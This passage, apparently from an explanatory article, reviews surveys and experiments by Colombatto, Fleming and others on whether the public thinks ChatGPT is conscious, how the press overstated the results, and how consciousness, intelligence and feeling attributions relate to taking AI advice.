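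Colombatto, Fleming and Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024 as part of their trust study. This time 57 per cent chose a point above the lowest. The mean was 21.51 and the median was 6.

The lower figures do not establish that belief in AI consciousness was declining. The two surveys questioned different people, and the second also included a quiz in which participants took advice from "ChatGPT". The quiz probably did not lower the ratings, because people who did it first gave a higher mean (24.18) than people who rated ChatGPT first (18.71), although the evidence for that difference was inconclusive. Colombatto and her co-authors suspect that the drop reflects differences between the samples. Among people who chose a rating above 1, the average was about 38 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, so nearly all of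 the change came from more people ruling out consciousness altogether.

### "Most people say yes"

The University of Waterloo's July 2024 press release was headlined "Is AI Conscious? Most people say yes". The survey asked participants to pick a number, not to answer yes or no. The 67 per cent majority includes everyone who chose a number above 1, whether 2 or 100, and half of the participants in the 2024 sample chose 6 or lower. Colombatto and Fleming are more careful in the abstract of the original paper, where they write that a majority were willing to attribute "some possibility of phenomenal consciousness" to LLMs.

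Even that wording reflects only one reading of an ambiguous scale. A rating of 20 could mean a one in five chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or that ChatGPT is definitely conscious but only slightly. The ratings cannot show which of these two beliefs a participant held. The paper's abstract suggests the first reading, while its conclusion refers to "varying degrees" of consciousness. In her interview with McKenzie, Colombatto likewise described some people as attributing a little consciousness to ChatGPT and others as willing to say that it is as conscious as a human.

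Journalists went further than the press release. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opens by claiming that most people believe LLMs have conscious experiences "just like humans", which could at best describe those near the top of the scale. The headline of Schwartz's TechRadar article, *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*, left out the matter of degree. Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* reported that two-thirds of people "erroneously" believe ChatGPT is conscious, but a survey of beliefs cannot show that those beliefs are wrong. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) has the same problem, since it cites the survey as evidence of "over-attribution".

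The exaggeration in the press began with the University of Waterloo's press release. Futurism took its headline word for word from Colombatto's comment in the release, which also stated that two-thirds of people think AI tools can have experiences "such as feelings and memories". The public treats these two very differently, and readily attributes memory and other thinking abilities to ChatGPT. In the 2024 sample, Colombatto and colleagues found an average rating of 59.39 for ten such abilities, against 12.25 for ten states such as happiness, fear and guilt.

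*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such surveys treat what people report as what they believe. A person can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. People can also imply consciousness, for instance by remarking that a chatbot "cares". Colombatto and her co-authors acknowledge that they relied on a single self-report question and suggest that less direct, behavioural measures might reveal more nuanced attitudes. A low but non-zero rating is especially hard to interpret, because it might express a real suspicion or just a reluctance to sound certain.

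A larger survey in Poland found a similar majority. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same 1 to 100 scale with 1,736 people, and 74 per cent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people slightly less. The American majority is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one sample. But the threshold was equally low in both surveys, so the Polish result adds little about how strongly people believe ChatGPT is conscious.

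Asking for a probability avoids some of the ambiguity. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. For 2024, the median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers. For 2100, it was 60 per cent among the public and 70 per cent among the researchers. The question covered any AI system, not just ChatGPT, and AI researchers are not the consciousness scientists whose views Colombatto and Fleming had in mind. Still, the typical member of the public seems to have thought conscious AI unlikely in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was "already a reality" for the public.

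### Consciousness, intelligence and advice

According to the Waterloo press release, believing that AI is conscious could increase people's trust in it, and too much trust could lead to emotional dependence and over-reliance. The trust study tested part of this concern, whether people who think ChatGPT is more conscious are also more willing to take its advice.

Participants answered 40 questions from Colombatto and Fleming's earlier confidence research, each asking which of two countries had the larger population. After each choice, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These answers actually came from people who had taken part in the earlier research, which let the researchers control the accuracy and format of the advice. The experiment therefore measured trust in answers labelled "ChatGPT", without the fluent explanations a real chatbot would give. About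 half of the participants answered the questions before rating ChatGPT's mental states, and the rest answered them afterwards.

The advice conflicted with a participant's first answer on 39 per cent of trials, and participants switched in 58 per cent of those cases. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, about as often as their first answers (62.7 per cent), so switching barely changed their final accuracy, which was 63.1 per cent.

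People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious took its advice slightly less often (r = −0.10). The researchers assessed this weak correlation with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for a positive correlation, compared with no correlation, was 0.02, meaning the data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if they rose together.

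That is strong evidence against the worry in its simple form, but the evidence against a correlation only just above zero is much weaker than 50 to 1. The researchers' test for a positive correlation gave equal prior weight to every value from zero to one, including very strong correlations that the data plainly contradict. The study also didn't settle whether there is a weak negative correlation or none. When the researchers tested for a correlation in either direction, the Bayes factor was 0.47, which favours no correlation by only about two to one. They had planned to keep recruiting until this comparison was conclusive or they reached 500 people, and they reached 500 first. They then excluded 90 people, 82 of them for too often failing to recall what ChatGPT had just chosen.

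The results were clearer when the researchers separated the two groups of mental states. People who thought ChatGPT more capable of thinking took more of its advice. Among people who thought it had little capacity for feeling, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its answer roughly three more times per hundred disagreements. Among people who gave similar ratings for thinking, those who gave higher ratings for feeling took less advice. The evidence for the link with intelligence is stronger. The negative link with experience was only just significant in the main conventional test (p = 0.042), although the Bayesian analysis supported it more strongly.

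Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of a reliable adviser, and emotion as a sign of a volatile or biased one. This could also explain why they found no link between consciousness ratings and trust. Consciousness ratings rose with both groups of states, whose opposite effects on trust may have cancelled out. The explanation fits a quiz about population figures, where emotion has no obvious use. But the researchers note that someone asking about a failing marriage might value an adviser's capacity for emotion more than its memory.

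These results do not show that believing in ChatGPT's intelligence made people follow its advice. Someone enthusiastic about technology might both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and take its advice. It seems less likely that following the advice led people to think ChatGPT was intelligent, because intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before the quiz (58.46) or after it (60.28). Colombatto and Fleming's earlier advice experiment provides stronger evidence about cause because they decided whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm, but they did not vary which mental states people attributed to the algorithm.

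Participants' stated trust in ChatGPT did not match their behaviour. Those who rated it as more conscious also said that they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25, Bayes factor above 40,000 in favour of a correlation). Colombatto and colleagues treat this as a gap between words and behaviour, and recommend measuring both. However, the question about general trust was also broader than the behavioural measure, which came from the countries task. When the researchers asked specifically about trust in ChatGPT on that task, the correlation with consciousness ratings was only 0.11, and the Bayesian test was inconclusive. Some participants may have trusted ChatGPT more, as they said, but on matters outside the task.

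### Companion apps and the direction of cause

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often gave higher consciousness ratings. In the 2024 study, participants separately reported how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as Replika and Character AI. When the researchers took all three into account, only use of social AI predicted higher consciousness ratings. Each step up an eight-point scale of use, from never to more than once a day, was associated with a rating about 4.5 points higher. The relationship for chatbots was close to zero. Some of the frequent ChatGPT users in 2023 may also have been using companion apps, which could explain part of the earlier result.

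Frequent users of social AI took less of ChatGPT's advice, while frequent users of digital assistants took more. This is another reason not to assume that a person who finds companionship in one AI system will defer to another on factual questions.

Using a companion app might persuade people that machines have experiences, or people who already think so might be more drawn to companion apps. Loneliness could also encourage both the use and the belief. The Polish study suggests that people see consciousness in ChatGPT partly because of unmet social needs, its human-like behaviour and their limited understanding of how it works, but this is an interpretation of the survey, which did not test it. Colombatto made the same point about ChatGPT in 2024, when she told McKenzie that more frequent use might lead people to see it as conscious, or the belief might come first.

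Experiments can better separate these possibilities. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how LLMs learn from data, but one presented LLMs as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated LLMs on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

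Participants who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected measures such as trust and general feelings about LLMs, but did not noticeably change beliefs about LLMs' mental capacities. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, produced the same pattern. In that experiment, participants who saw the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

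Participants were randomly assigned to the videos, so the companion message must have caused the higher ratings. It is less certain what changed in people's minds, because the video described LLMs as having agency and intentions, and the questionnaire then asked about intentions. Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard. A short video is also a poor substitute for months of conversation with Replika. But the experiment shows that marketing a chatbot as a friend could lead people to attribute more of a mind to it without any change to the chatbot.

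### Colombatto's public statements

In the press release, Colombatto said that the survey showed "the power of language", because a conversation alone can make people think that an agent very unlike them has a mind. The survey is weak support for this because it did not vary what participants had talked about with ChatGPT, or whether they had talked to it at all. Experiments with the conversation itself provide better evidence. Colombatto and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and colleagues, who found that reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to it.

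The content of a conversation also affects how conscious an AI seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which LLM dialogue seemed more conscious when it contained emotion and reflection on the system's own thinking, while apparent knowledge had less effect. The same cue made some readers more inclined to see consciousness and others less. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, remarks such as "I might be wrong" can have this effect. Colombatto and Fleming propose that AI systems should tell users how confident they are. If such remarks do have this effect, a chatbot that voices its doubts in the first person could help users judge its answers but also seem more conscious to them. Giving a percentage instead might avoid this, though none of these studies compared the two.

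A developer can add or remove such remarks with little change to the underlying system. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) therefore proposes varying the outward signs of consciousness separately from the properties that would make a system a subject under its theory. If people's judgements change with the signs, the result shows how people attribute consciousness and gives no reason to think the system itself has changed.

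Colombatto does not say in these publications and interviews whether she thinks any AI system is conscious. In the press release, she reported that "most experts deny that current AI could be conscious". The 2024 paper called the public's ratings somewhat surprising because specialists considered consciousness in LLMs highly unlikely, whereas the 2025 paper described the extent of consciousness in current systems as "contentious". The title of her October 2025 episode of PRISM's podcast, "Perceptions of Consciousness, Intelligence, and Trust in Large Language Models", also emphasizes what people perceive.

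She was more direct about policy in the University of Waterloo release, where she said that those who design and regulate AI should give weight to public beliefs as well as expert consensus. She reasoned that consciousness is related to abilities on which moral responsibility depends, such as planning, acting intentionally and exercising self-control. Neither survey measured whether people who thought ChatGPT more conscious would also hold it responsible for its mistakes, so that step in her argument still needs evidence. But her conclusion does not depend on the public being right. A designer has reason to care if users believe that a companion app suffers when they delete it, even if it feels nothing.

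Colombatto also sees a conflict between encouraging people to use AI and making sure they use it well. She told McKenzie that AI tools can make work more efficient, but that students may learn less if the tools do their thinking for them. She recommended that people produce their own answer before consulting ChatGPT, then check its answer against other sources. Participants in the trust study had to answer before seeing ChatGPT's supposed choice, but they still deferred to it in more than half of the disagreements, even though the advice was no more accurate than their own answers.
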